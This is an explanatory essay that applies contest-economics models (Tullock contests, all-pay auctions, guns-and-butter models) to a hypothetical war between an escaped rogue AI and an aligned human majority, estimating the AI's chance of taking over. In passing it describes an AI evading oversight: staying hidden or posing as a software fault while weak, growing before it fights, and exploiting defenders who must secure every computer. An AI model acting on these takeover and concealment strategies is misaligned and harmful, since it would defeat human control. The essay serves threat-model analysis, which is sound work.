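# Unequal stakes and opportunity costs in a conflict between a rogue AI and an aligned majority

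## What does it mean for one side to have more at stake or less to give up?

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and has escaped their control. It would probably start with few resources. Its opponents, humans and the AI systems that act on their behalf (the aligned majority), would hold most of the world's computing power, energy and money. But they would also want to keep eating, heating their homes and raising children, and any electricity they used in the conflict would be unavailable for those purposes. The rogue AI may have no other use for its resources. How far this offsets its initial disadvantage is a fairly recent question among people who study AI risk, though economists have modeled the choice between producing and fighting since the 1950s.

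In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of an unaligned AI that holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the long-run future. Humans hold the other 99%, but they spend only a tenth of it on that purpose and live on the rest. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence, ten times its share of the resources.

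### The rule to which this is an exception

Christiano's example is an exception to the more hopeful strategy-stealing assumption, which gives the post its title. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it. If the assumption holds, humans with 99% of the resources should end up with roughly 99% of the influence, however clever the AI's plans are. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain symmetric games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could have played the same strategy.

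In the post's comments, the writer Wei Dai objected to the word "assumption" because Christiano seemed to be recommending that people work to make it true. Christiano replied that it was something to assume for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

The argument behind it is a theorem by Jessica Taylor, in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Each player chooses an action, and the rules of the game then divide one unit of "shares" among the players, which might stand for control of the universe. The rules treat all players alike. Suppose there are 100 players, one of them the rogue AI and the other 99 the majority. The majority learns the AI's policy and has each of its members follow that policy independently. All 100 players are then doing the same thing, so each of them, including the AI, expects one hundredth of the shares. In general,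 for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares. The proof divides the majority into k − 1 blocks, each as big as the minority, and has every block copy the minority's policy. The blocks need not coordinate with one another, and this helps because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round.

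The theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that the majority knows the AI's policy and that it can use that policy itself. Taylor concedes that the second is unclear in the real world, where the right way to gain resources depends on one's position. If both hold, the theorem guarantees the majority a minimum payoff. In some symmetric games the majority can do far better. For example, if the prize goes to everyone who names the most popular number, a majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly all of it. But the guaranteed minimum cannot be raised in general. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition of almost two thirds of the players can get no more than half.

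None of these conditions fails in Christiano's example, but the theorem counts players and assumes that each one competes with everything it has. The ninety-nine other blocks could copy the AI's whole strategy, but they are unwilling to commit all their resources as it does. Each commits only a tenth, so in effect 9.9 blocks face one, and the AI gets 1/10.9 of the shares, or about 9%.

### A formula for contests

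Economists have a standard way to write this sort of arithmetic. A contest is a situation in which each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize and does not get them back if it loses. A contest success function is a formula that turns both sides' spending into each side's chance. The most common one, the ratio form, is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where x is the rogue AI's effort, y is the majority's effort and p is the AI's chance of winning.

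Effort means whatever a side puts into the conflict. Economists have counted working hours as effort in rivalries inside a firm, money in lawsuits and advertising, and the military capacity produced by labour and arms together in wars (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013, *Contest functions*). For a rogue AI, effort would presumably be computing time, electricity, money and whatever these can buy.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, explained that p can be either the probability that a side takes the whole prize or the share of the prize it takes. Christiano's 10% is a share. In a fight to the finish, p should be read as a probability, and a 9% chance of losing everything is much more alarming than losing 9% of the future to somebody else.

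The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, describes it as the degree to which a preponderance of force turns into a difference in success. A side's odds of winning, p/(1 − p), equal (x/y)^m, so doubling its effort doubles its odds at m = 1 and quadruples them at m = 2. At m = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. *That's the ticket*, a paper on laboratory contests, favors explaining the rules to subjects this way. Jia and colleagues interpret m as a measure of noise. When m is near zero, effort hardly matters and luck decides the outcome, while at very high values the side with the larger effort always wins, however small its lead.

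Christiano's AI has an effort of 1. The majority's effort is 9.9 if it uses a tenth of its resources, and 99 if it uses all of them.

| Decisiveness (m) | AI's chance or share if the majority spends a tenth | AI's chance or share if the majority spends everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

At m = 2 the AI's chance of winning is back to about 1%, equal to its share of resources, but its single-mindedness still helps it more than at m = 1. The majority's restraint multiplies the AI's odds by ten when m is 1 and by a hundred when m is 2, though from a much lower starting figure. If the majority's spending fell to about 1% of its resources, the two efforts would be equal and the AI would have an even chance at every value of m.

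Decisiveness also changes how much an extra unit of effort helps a weak side. When m is 1 or below, each further unit adds less to its chance of winning than the one before. When m is above 1, each further unit adds more, up to a point that Hirshleifer gives. At m = 2, the weaker side reaches that point when its chance of winning is a quarter, which takes an effort of about 5.7 against an effort of 9.9. An AI with an effort of 1 is well below that point, so it would have good reason to grow before it fights, if it can.

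The coalition argument fits into the same formula. With many contestants, each one's chance of winning is its own effort raised to the power m, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts raised to that power. Suppose the majority uses all its resources, but as 99 separate copies of the AI, each with an effort of 1. The AI's chance is then exactly one hundredth for any m, consistent with the theorem. Pooling the 99 units into a single effort is better for the majority when m is above 1 and worse when m is below 1. The figures in the top row of the table are therefore a problem for a majority that has to fight as one.

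In these terms, the strategy-stealing assumption claims that a unit of effort counts the same whichever side spends it, which need not be true. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) gives a version of the formula for cases such as an attack on a prepared defence, where equal forces do not have equal chances. If the AI's effort counted double, its 9.2% chance would become 16.8%. A rogue AI might well be more skilled than its opponents, or less, but that is a separate question from how much effort it is willing to spend.

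An alternative to the ratio form is the difference form, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two efforts, so a side that makes no effort still has some chance. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited a conflict with refuges and poor information. A rogue AI that hides copies of itself on rented servers sounds more like the second case. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, found no consensus on which form is better. The ratio form has a practical advantage for this question because it depends only on the relative size of the efforts, so efforts of 1 and 9.9 give the same answer whether the unit is a dollar or a data centre. Under the difference form, the answer changes if effort is counted in cents instead of dollars, as Corchón points out in *The theory of contests*,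 and nobody knows which unit is right.

### Stake, opportunity cost and budget

So far we have assumed that the AI spends 100% of its resources and the majority spends 10%, without explaining why. People tend to explain the gap by saying that the AI "has less to lose" or "wants it more", but these phrases combine three differences that can exist separately. A lawsuit can illustrate all three.

- **A larger stake.** A tenant who fights an eviction is fighting for a home, the landlord for one flat out of forty.
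- **A lower opportunity cost.** A retired man can spend every afternoon on a dispute over a fence, while his neighbour, a self-employed plumber, loses half a day's pay each time.
- **A smaller budget.** A corner shop that sues a supermarket chain can pay its lawyer for two weeks, and the chain can pay for years.

A side's stake is how much it values winning over losing, measured by the resources it would give up to win. Its opportunity cost is the value it could have had by keeping its resources out of the conflict. In Corchón's general definition of a contest, these are separate terms in a side's payoff, which is its chance of winning times the value it puts on the prize, minus the cost of its effort. Each side has its own valuation and cost function.

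People confuse having more at stake with having less to give up because both can have the same effect on behavior. Suppose a side's payoff is pV − cx, where p is its chance of winning, V is the stake, x is its effort, and c is the cost of one unit of effort. Dividing by c gives p(V/c) − x, which is largest at the same x. A side that halves its cost therefore behaves like one that doubles its stake, and an observer who sees only the spending can't tell which happened. The two can safely be treated as one thing as long as every unit of effort costs the same and nobody runs out of money.

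Both conditions look doubtful for a rogue AI and an aligned majority. The majority might give up luxuries first and food last, so its opportunity cost per unit of effort would rise as it spends more. Corchón's definition also sets no budget limit, so a side can choose any level of effort and stops when more is no longer worth what it gives up. An AI with 1% of the world's resources may run out long before that point. Once it has committed everything, doubling its stake changes nothing because it has no more to spend.

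The differences can also favour opposite sides. People who would die if they lost have an enormous stake in winning, but they also give up a great deal with every unit they spend. The majority could therefore have more at stake than the AI and still fight at a tenth of its strength. Christiano's example fixes the spending but leaves the motives open, so it doesn't show which difference explains the spending.

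The size of the majority's stake also depends on whether it is measured by people's current preferences or by those they would hold on reflection. Christiano suggested looking only at the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term, and held that an AI which cares more about the long term gains an advantage only once. Wei Dai called this "too glib". If people who thought it over properly would wish they had put far more weight on the distant future, then devoting nine tenths of their resources to the present is partly a mistake, and a serious one. Christiano shared the worry that people might not understand or care about the long-term future. The stake people act on is the one that matters for predicting a conflict, but the stake they would hold on reflection seems a better measure of how bad a loss would be, and it could be much larger.

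### Where the models come from

Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first model, in 1954, of the choice between producing things and taking what others have produced. Haavelmo wanted to explain why some regions are richer than others, according to the University of Oslo's *main research areas* page, and other economists almost entirely ignored this part of his work. The ratio form appeared in a 1958 model of advertising. It became standard after Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which firms spend money on lobbyists to win a monopoly or a tariff instead of earning a profit by making something.

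In Tullock's contests, the prize is fixed. From 1988 on, Jack Hirshleifer built models in which the size of the prize depends on what the two sides do, and resources used for fighting can't also be used for production or consumption. Accounting for this opportunity cost led him to the paradox of power, the result that the poorer side often improves its relative position because it rationally fights harder.

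These economists were writing about lobbyists, armies, strikers and litigants, so applying their formulas to a rogue AI is an extrapolation. The weakest point is probably m. Humans have never fought a war with a rogue AI, so there is no such war from which to estimate m, and in Christiano's example raising m from 1 to 2 cuts the AI's chance to a ninth.

Little work makes the connection, and what exists is recent. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and that most of what they have written weighs the risk against economic growth. The paper draws on the economics of predation, with Viking raiders among its examples. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and Swoboda, 2026) uses a contest success function in the difference form, but its contestants are two states racing to build superintelligence.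 *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is the closest in subject, with humans and an AI dividing one unit of resources. The two sides bargain, so the model has no contest success function, but it gives each side its own loss from conflict. Humans lose some fraction of what they had before the AI existed, and the AI loses some fraction of the output it could have had with all the resources at full productivity. The model allows the AI's fraction to be zero.

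## Does the side that values winning more win more often?

Christiano's example can't be used to test whether the side that values winning more is more likely to win, because it doesn't let each side choose its effort in response to the other's. If both sides have the resources for any level of effort they choose, the side that values winning more is more likely to win. A rogue AI with a small share of the world's resources would not have that freedom, and this changes the answer almost completely.

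### Letting both sides choose

Write a for the AI's stake divided by the cost of one unit of its effort, and b for the same ratio on the majority's side. The AI chooses its effort x to make pa − x as large as possible. The majority chooses y to do the same for (1 − p)b − y. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts at which neither side would gain by changing its own effort alone. At that point the last unit of effort must bring each side exactly what it costs, and with the ratio form this gives

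x = a · m · p(1 − p)

y = b · m · p(1 − p)

Everything after a and b is identical in the two lines, so x/y = a/b: the efforts stand in the same ratio as the stakes. The AI's chance is therefore

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

If the AI's stake is four times the majority's and m is 1, the AI makes four times the majority's effort and wins 80% of the time. If m is 0.5, luck matters more and the AI wins 67% of the time.

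Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, proved the proportional rule for a wider class of contests in which the outcome depends only on the ratio of the efforts and a draw is possible. It holds whichever side gets the draws. It does not hold for the difference form, for which Hirshleifer also allowed the two sides to value the prize differently. In that form, given the current efforts, one more unit shifts the chances by the same amount whichever side adds it. If the stakes differ, that unit can't exactly break even for both sides at once. Unless they randomize, at most one side makes any effort, and if one does, it is the side with the larger stake.

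Halving a side's unit cost is still equivalent to doubling its stake. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) showed this for any number of contestants at m = 1. The limiting case looks alarming, because an AI with no other use for its resources has a unit cost near zero, so a is enormous and p is close to 100%.

The majority would barely resist such an opponent. With b at 1 and m at 1, its effort is 0.25 when the stakes are equal, 0.16 when the AI's stake is four times as large, and about 0.01 when it is a hundred times as large. Resistance achieves less and less against a side that will put in more effort anyway. Unequal skill discourages people in much the same way. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) gives an example in which two equally effective contestants who value a prize equally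 spend a combined half of its value fighting over it. If one of them is four times as effective, the paper's formula gives a combined 32%.

Skill can also cancel a difference in stakes. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) surveys contests whose sides differ in how much they value the prize and how much their effort achieves, and finds that an advantage in one can make up for a lack of the other. If each unit of the majority's effort counts four times as much as a unit of the AI's, an AI that values winning four times as much as the majority has only an even chance at m = 1.

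They also studied prizes that the loser can buy from the winner afterwards. Both sides then fight for the same resale price, so how much each values the prize no longer affects how hard it fights. Resale probably would not help people who had lost control of the world, since they would have nothing left to buy it back with.

### Contests that the larger effort always wins

The formula for p stops working when m is too high. The side with the smaller stake, L, expects a payoff of L(1 − p)(1 − mp), where p is now the other side's chance of winning. When mp is above 1, its payoff is negative, and that side would do better to make no effort. But then the other side would need only a token effort, and the side with the smaller stake would start competing again, so no fixed pair of efforts is stable.

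Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, proved that a stable pair exists exactly when m is no higher than 1/p. Their two contestants value the prize equally and differ in effectiveness, but unequal stakes reduce to the same problem if each side's effort is counted as a fraction of its stake. With H for the larger stake, the condition becomes

m ≤ 1 + (L/H)^m

When the stakes are equal, m can go up to 2. The limit falls to about 1.19 when one side's stakes are four times the other's, and to barely above 1 when the difference is very large. Above the limit, at least one side has to randomize, as a penalty taker in football does, so that the other can't exploit a predictable choice.

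The extreme case is the all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder always wins and the loser also forfeits its bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries describe the equilibrium for two bidders with different stakes in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996), and credit it partly to Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989). Call the larger stake H and the smaller one L. The side with the larger stake picks its bid at random between 0 and L, with every amount equally likely. It never needs to go higher, because the other side would not bid more than the prize is worth to it. The side with the smaller stake bids nothing with probability 1 − L/H, and otherwise chooses its bid the same way. Each side is equally likely to win when both bid, so the side with the smaller stake wins with probability L/(2H).

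| Larger stake ÷ smaller stake | Chance of the side with the smaller stake at m = 1 | Its chance in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

With fixed efforts, as in Christiano's example, raising m from 1 to 3 cut the weaker side's chance from 9% to 0.1%. When the sides choose their efforts, even perfect decisiveness cuts it by slightly less than half. The stronger side uses its position partly to save effort, which leaves it vulnerable when the weaker side occasionally makes a serious bid. The contest doesn't have to be perfectly decisive for this to happen. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, cites a result from Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, that for every m of at least 2, the ratio form has an equilibrium with the same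 expected spending as the auction. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, proved that the two-player contest has only one equilibrium in randomized strategies.

These calculations assume that each side knows the other's stake, but humans might have only a vague idea of what a rogue AI wants. Kirkegaard finds that this matters a good deal. When both stakes are common knowledge and one of two equal sides comes to value the prize more, total expected spending in the auction falls because the other side is less willing to bid. When each side's exact stake is private, a slight advantage for one side makes both spend more, however small the uncertainty. When the difference is very large, the side with the lower stake spends almost nothing in either case.

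### What a budget does

The analysis so far ignores wealth. To include it, we can measure effort and stakes in units of the world's total resources and assume that each unit of effort uses one unit of resources. If the majority's stake is exactly 1 and the AI's is again four times as large, the AI would have to spend 64% of the world's resources to get its 80% chance, and the majority would spend 16%. If the AI has only 5%, it spends all of it, the majority spends about 17%, and the AI's chance drops to 22%.

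Yamazaki (2008), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure‐Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a contest with unequal stakes, effectiveness and budgets has exactly one equilibrium in fixed efforts under standard assumptions (m ≤ 1 for the ratio form). A simpler proof in Yamazaki's *On the Unique Existence of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium in Smooth Asymmetric Contests* shows that a side with a limited budget makes the effort it would have chosen without a limit if it can afford to, and otherwise spends everything it has. Budgets therefore affect the outcome only when at least one side can't afford the effort it would otherwise choose.

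The 22% takes a few lines to derive at m = 1. Let ρ be the AI's resource share and let v, the stake multiple, be the majority's stake divided by the value of all resources now in existence. The AI spends ρ. An effort of y gives the majority a payoff of

v · y/(ρ + y) − y

and the last unit of effort just pays for itself when vρ/(ρ + y)² = 1. The two efforts then add up to √(vρ), so the majority's best reply is

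y = √(vρ) − ρ

The AI's chance of winning is its own effort divided by total effort, which comes to √(ρ/v). For ρ = 5% and v = 1, that is 22%. The majority can't spend more than the 1 − ρ it owns, and it reaches this limit when v equals 1/ρ. For any higher v the AI's chance stays at ρ, so in general it is the larger of ρ and √(ρ/v). If v were below ρ, the majority would not fight at all.

| AI's resource share (ρ) | Majority's stake multiple (v) | AI's chance of winning | Share of its own resources the majority diverts |
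|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 4 | 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 25 | 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 100% |
| 10% | 1 | 32% | 24% |
| 10% | 4 | 16% | 59% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 100% |

Christiano's majority, which spends a tenth of its resources against an AI with 1%, falls close to the top row. In this model, that spending implies a v of about 1.2, which means the humans act as if the long-run future were worth only slightly more to them than everything they own today.

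The table does not show the AI's own stake, which only has to be large enough for the AI to spend everything. That threshold is low. In the top row it is about 11% of the world's resources, and a stake of 1.2 times all existing resources is enough in every row. Once the AI is spending everything, the majority's stake determines how much of its resource advantage the majority uses.

Once the AI is spending its whole budget, it matters why its unit cost falls, which it didn't without the limit. If the cost falls because the AI has even less use for its resources elsewhere, its chance of winning stays the same, since it was already spending all of them. But its chance goes up if it finds a more efficient way to fight, so that the same money buys twice the effort.

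Because of the square root, quadrupling v only halves the AI's chance of winning. The AI's chance is also highest relative to its share of the world's resources when that share is very small. With v at 1, an AI with a ten-thousandth of the resources has a 1% chance, a hundred times its share, because a majority that weighs the conflict against other uses of its resources spends only about 1% of them on so weak an opponent. An AI with 1% of the resources has a 10% chance, ten times its share, and one with a quarter has a 50% chance, twice its share.

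These figures are for m = 1. Against a majority with v = 1, an AI with 1% of resources has about a 25% chance of winning at m = 0.5 and a 3% chance at m = 2. In an all-pay auction it would have almost no chance, because the majority could win for certain by spending a little over 1% of the world's resources. The weaker side kept at least half of its chance in the table before last only because the stronger side had to guess its bid, and a small budget removes most of that uncertainty.

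The AI's chance of winning changes little if the resources the majority holds back from the conflict are valuable only when the majority survives. The majority's payoff treats them as valuable even if it loses, which a critic might say is wrong for a fight to the death, since the dead can't use what they saved. If savings count only on survival, the majority's best reply becomes √(ρ² + vρ) − ρ, which is always higher, but not by much. For v = 1, the AI's chance with a tenth of the resources falls from 32% to 30%, and with a hundredth it hardly changes, because the majority expects to survive and cares about what it will have left.

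### How large is the majority's stake?

The stake multiple v is a rate of exchange between resources and the risk of losing, so it can be 25 even though nobody can give up more than everything they have. A majority with v = 4 would give up 4% of the world's resources to cut its risk of losing by one percentage point. The highest values in the table are demanding. At v = 100, people would divert about half of the world's resources to bring a 2% risk down to 1%. This would be the second half, which includes their food and heating, and in the model these are worth no more than luxuries.

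The v people should have depends on what they would lose. If the AI only took everything they own today, v would be about 1. If it also killed them, they would lose their lives and everything they and their descendants would have produced and enjoyed, so v should be well above 1. It is harder to estimate v for a permanent loss of control without death. People who care mostly about being fed and comfortable might put it below 1 if they trusted the AI to look after them. People who care about who shapes the future might put it almost as high as they would for extinction.

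The AI could have as much at stake as the majority, since both would be fighting for the same future. An AI with enough resources to choose its effort freely would gain an advantage from wanting that future more than humans do. But if the AI has only 1% or 10% of resources, it hardly matters which side has more at stake. The majority's problem is then whether it acts on its own stake.

There are reasons to expect an aligned majority to act on a stake much smaller than its members' combined stakes. Economists have long puzzled over how little people spend on lobbying compared with what they stand to gain. Hillman and Riley attributed this to differences in stakes, which keep contenders with little to gain out of the contest. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* offers an explanation that fits an aligned majority better. When everyone on a side benefits from its victory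 whether or not they helped, total spending stays below the average stake of an individual contender, however many people would benefit.

Survival is a benefit of this kind. Suppose the majority as a whole has v = 25 but consists of 25 equal blocs, each of which decides for itself and counts only its own survival. Each bloc then has a stake of 1, and in equilibrium the blocs together make as much effort as a single majority with v = 1. The chance of winning for an AI with 1% of the resources rises from 2% to 10%.

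Rivals for a private prize behave differently. In the model by Díaz-García and colleagues, with three contestants of equal cost, the one with the smallest stake stays out if each of the other two has at least twice its stake. But each of those two wants the prize for itself, and states can't divide up human survival according to who contributed most. A side may also contain people who would rather see it lose. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) deals with groups whose victory would be good for some members and bad for others. On the human side, the members who stood to lose from victory would include anyone who hoped for an AI takeover or whom the AI had paid.

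People who think there is a 4% chance that the threat is real will fight as if their stake were 4% of its true size. A v of 25 then falls to 1, and if the threat is real, the AI again has a 10% chance of winning instead of 2%.

Short horizons have a similar effect. A permanent yearly benefit is worth 100 times its annual amount to someone who discounts future benefits at 1% a year, but only ten times to someone who discounts them at 10%. If most of the stake lies in the future, the higher rate cuts v to about a tenth and roughly triples the AI's chance of winning. A government that looks only as far as the next election may value future benefits even less.

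These reductions multiply. A majority might have a v of 100 if it acted as one, believed in the danger and gave the future its full weight. If it instead thinks the threat has a 50% chance of being real, gives the future half its full weight and splits into five blocs, its effective v is 5. It then spends about a fifth of its resources instead of all of them, and an AI with 1% of resources has a 4.5% chance of winning instead of 1%. This is a serious mistake, but the square root makes its effect smaller than a twentyfold error in the stake might suggest.

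Disbelief is probably the easiest of these to correct, since an open attack would quickly convince most people. A rogue AI that understood this would have a reason to stay hidden, or to pass for an ordinary software fault, while it was weak. The majority's v would then be lowest when the AI was easiest to resist.

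## How hard does each side fight when fighting means producing less?

The contests so far have had a fixed prize. In a conflict over the whole economy, the people and machines that fight would otherwise have produced part of what the winner gets. Economists study this trade-off with guns-and-butter models, in which each side divides its resources between fighting and producing, and the two sides then fight over what they have produced. Hirshleifer (1991) used such a model in *The Paradox of Power* to explain why poorer combatants often gain ground on richer ones.

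Somewhat surprisingly, a small rogue AI in these models has, in most cases, the same chance of winning whether it has no other use for its resources or strongly wants to spend them on something else.

### Equal arms from unequal wealth

Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out a simple version. Measure everything as a share of the world's resources, so that the rogue AI holds ρ and the majority holds 1 − ρ. The AI turns x of its resources into guns, and the majority turns y of its own into guns. Both make butter with the rest, at one unit of butter per unit of resources, and all the butter goes into one pot:

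B = 1 − x − y

The winner takes the pot, B, and the ratio form gives the AI's chance of winning, p. So the AI tries to maximize pB, and the majority tries to maximize (1 − p)B.

One more unit of guns raises the AI's chance by mp(1 − p)/x. It also shrinks the pot by one unit, but the AI only feels that loss if it wins, so the expected cost is p. Setting the gain equal to the cost, and doing the same for the majority, gives

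x = m(1 − p)B

y = mpB

The two sides must then have the same number of guns. If the AI had more, p would be above one half, but then the two equations would imply that it had fewer. With x = y, each side spends m/(2(m + 1)) of the world's resources on guns, regardless of how the wealth was divided at the start. When m is 1, that share is a quarter.

If an AI has 30% of the world's resources and the majority has 70%, then at m = 1 each side puts 25% of the world's resources into guns. That is five sixths of what the AI has and a little over a third of what the majority has. The remaining 50% becomes butter, and each side has an even chance of getting it.

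This is the strong form of the paradox of power. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* distinguishes it from a weak form, in which the poorer side narrows the gap without closing it. Hirshleifer's historical example was poor nomads who preyed on much richer cities and empires. But the paradox concerns only relative positions. If nobody had fought, the AI in the example could have had 30 units of butter and the majority 70, but now each expects 25.

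Both sides would be better off if they both disarmed, but neither can safely disarm first, because under the ratio form a single gun wins everything against an unarmed opponent. Caruso reports that Skaperdas found peaceful outcomes in 1992 with a formula that leaves an unarmed side some chance of winning. Peace then requires arms to be fairly ineffective and the two sides to be about equally productive. If their productivity differs enough, only the less productive side arms.

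Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that, in this model, a more destructive war doesn't change how much either side arms. If the fighting destroys a fifth of the butter, the gain from one more gun falls by a fifth, and so does the loss from giving up butter to make it.

### When the AI can't afford a quarter

The two sides can arm equally only if the poorer side has as many resources as it wants to put into fighting. At m = 1, the AI has too little when it holds less than 25% of the total. It then puts everything into fighting and produces nothing.

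The majority's best reply takes only a few lines to work out. With x fixed at ρ, its payoff is

y/(ρ + y) · (1 − ρ − y)

which multiplies out to

y/(ρ + y) − y

This is exactly the payoff of a majority that fights for a fixed prize with a stake multiple of 1. The answer is therefore the same too. The majority spends √ρ − ρ on guns, and the AI's chance of winning is

p = √ρ

An AI with 1% of the world's resources again wins 10% of the time, and one with 4% wins 20% of the time.

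The same rule appears in *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* for two nations that fight equally well over a disputed territory worth as much as their combined resources. The poorer nation puts all its resources into fighting when they are worth less than a quarter of the territory.

A majority that accepts a 10% risk from an AI with 1% of the world's resources need not be foolish or apathetic. Doubling its spending on guns would cut the risk to 5.3%, but would also lower its expected butter from 81% of the world's potential output to 77%.

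Maximizing expected butter may be a sensible way to decide for a farmer facing raiders who come back every year, but people who might lose everything permanently should have a higher stake multiple, which would lead them to accept the cut in output.

A side this poor can also expect to gain from the conflict in absolute terms. An AI that starts with 1% of the world's resources expects to end up with 9% of the world's potential output, compared with 1% if everyone kept what they had. The advantage disappears when the AI starts with exactly 25%, and an AI richer than that would do better if property were secure.

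To choose its best reply, the majority needs to know how many resources the AI has, but little about what it wants. If the majority underestimates those resources, it devotes too little to guns and the AI becomes more likely to win. For example, suppose the AI holds 1% of the world's resources but the majority believes it holds 0.25%. The majority then devotes 4.75% of the world's resources to guns, and the AI's chance of winning rises from 10% to 17%.

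The finding that both sides arm equally is more fragile than the square-root rule. In *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1997) found that a side with a larger endowment gets a larger share of income. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that wealth makes no difference only if neither side minds risk and each side's work can freely replace the other's. If the economy needs some work from both, the poorer side has a reason to keep producing.

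We can calculate how much this matters for a rogue AI from Hirshleifer's equations, which *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) writes out with an index of how complementary the two sides' work is. The model above has an index of 1. Raising the index to 2, with m still at 1, lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 46% for an AI with 40% of the resources, and from 32% to 28% for an AI with 10%. For an AI with 1%, the chance hardly changes.

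### The side that produces more fights less

The two sides have so far been equally good at making butter. Let β₁ be the butter that the majority gets from one unit of resources and β₂ the butter that the AI gets, while both still make guns equally well. If both can afford the arms they want, the majority's arms relative to the AI's are

y/x = (β₂/β₁)^(1/(1 + m))

At m = 1, a majority four times as productive as the AI has half as many guns and wins only a third of the time, because it gives up four units of butter for every gun while the AI gives up one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect this to a long period of history when the people who lived best were kings, lords and knights, who got their income by force and produced very little.

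The formula gives a near-certain win to a side with zero productivity, which could describe a rogue AI with no use for butter, but only if that side has enough resources to fight as hard as the formula requires. If the majority is four times as productive as the AI, the formula applies only when the AI holds at least 44% of the world's resources. Below that, the AI spends all it has on fighting and wins with probability √ρ, as before. Its productivity no longer matters because it produces nothing, and the majority's doesn't matter because it scales the whole pot without changing the best way to defend it.

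Suppose instead that the AI is four times as productive as the majority at making something it wants. Once it holds a ninth of the world's resources, it stops putting everything into fighting, and its chance of winning stays at one third however much richer it becomes. An AI that is very good at making what it wants gives up more by fighting, so it has a reason to keep some resources for production, at least in a model that lasts for one round.

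### When only the majority's output is at risk

In the shared-pot model, a side that loses the conflict also loses its own butter. In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025), the attacker keeps its own butter whatever happens and takes the defender's if it wins. The defender can at best keep what it has. The paper's examples of attackers are bandits, insurgents and hackers, and some of the attackers it considers live entirely off the conflict.

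In one of their examples, the attacker has 1 unit of resources and the defender has 8, and both need the same amount of resources to make a gun. The attacker spends its whole unit on guns, while the defender spends 2 units on guns and uses the other 6 to make butter. The attacker wins one time in three, although it started with a ninth of the resources. Its expected income is 2 units, twice what it could have produced in peace, while the defender's is 4, half of what it could have produced.

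An attacker that spends everything on fighting makes no butter, so it doesn't matter whether its butter would have been safe. The defender therefore faces the same decision as the majority in the shared-pot model, and the √ρ rule applies to both. Here the rule gives one third, the square root of one ninth.

The two models differ in when the attacker stops spending everything on guns. If it could lose its own butter, it has less reason to make any, so it keeps spending everything on guns until it is richer. If its butter is safe, it starts producing at a lower level of resources. In that case, with equal costs, the defender's best choice is to spend 27.6% of its resources on guns, and the attacker's is to spend an amount equal to 17.1% of the defender's resources. The attacker therefore spends everything on guns if it has less than about 14.6% of the total resources. Above that, its chance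 of winning stays at 38%.

Chowdhury and Topolyan's formula gives the attacker a larger effort, 31% of the defender's resources, but that effort doesn't satisfy their own equations. The same error seems to explain their finding that for some costs there is no equilibrium in fixed efforts. With the attacker's effort corrected, there is an equilibrium for those costs too. The error doesn't affect the example with 1 and 8 units.

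They also let the two sides need different amounts of resources to make a gun, and this difference can matter more than wealth. In another of their examples, the defender has 9.5 times the attacker's resources but needs four times as much to make each gun. It ends up with fewer guns than the attacker, 0.84 against 1, and loses 54% of the time. A majority could be in this position if it has to secure every computer in the world against an AI that needs to break into only some of them.

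A rogue AI is probably closer to the shared-pot model. A raider who loses can go home to his farm, but people who defeated a rogue AI would presumably shut it down and take back its servers. If the AI could permanently hide some of its resources from the majority, it would fall between the two models, with a cut-off between 14.6% and 25% of the total.

### Does it help to want nothing else?

An attacker in these models values consumption as much as anyone else does. It puts all its resources into fighting because that is the best way to get more to consume. An AI that cares only about winning, not consumption, would also put everything into fighting. The majority faces the same effort in both cases, so it responds the same way.

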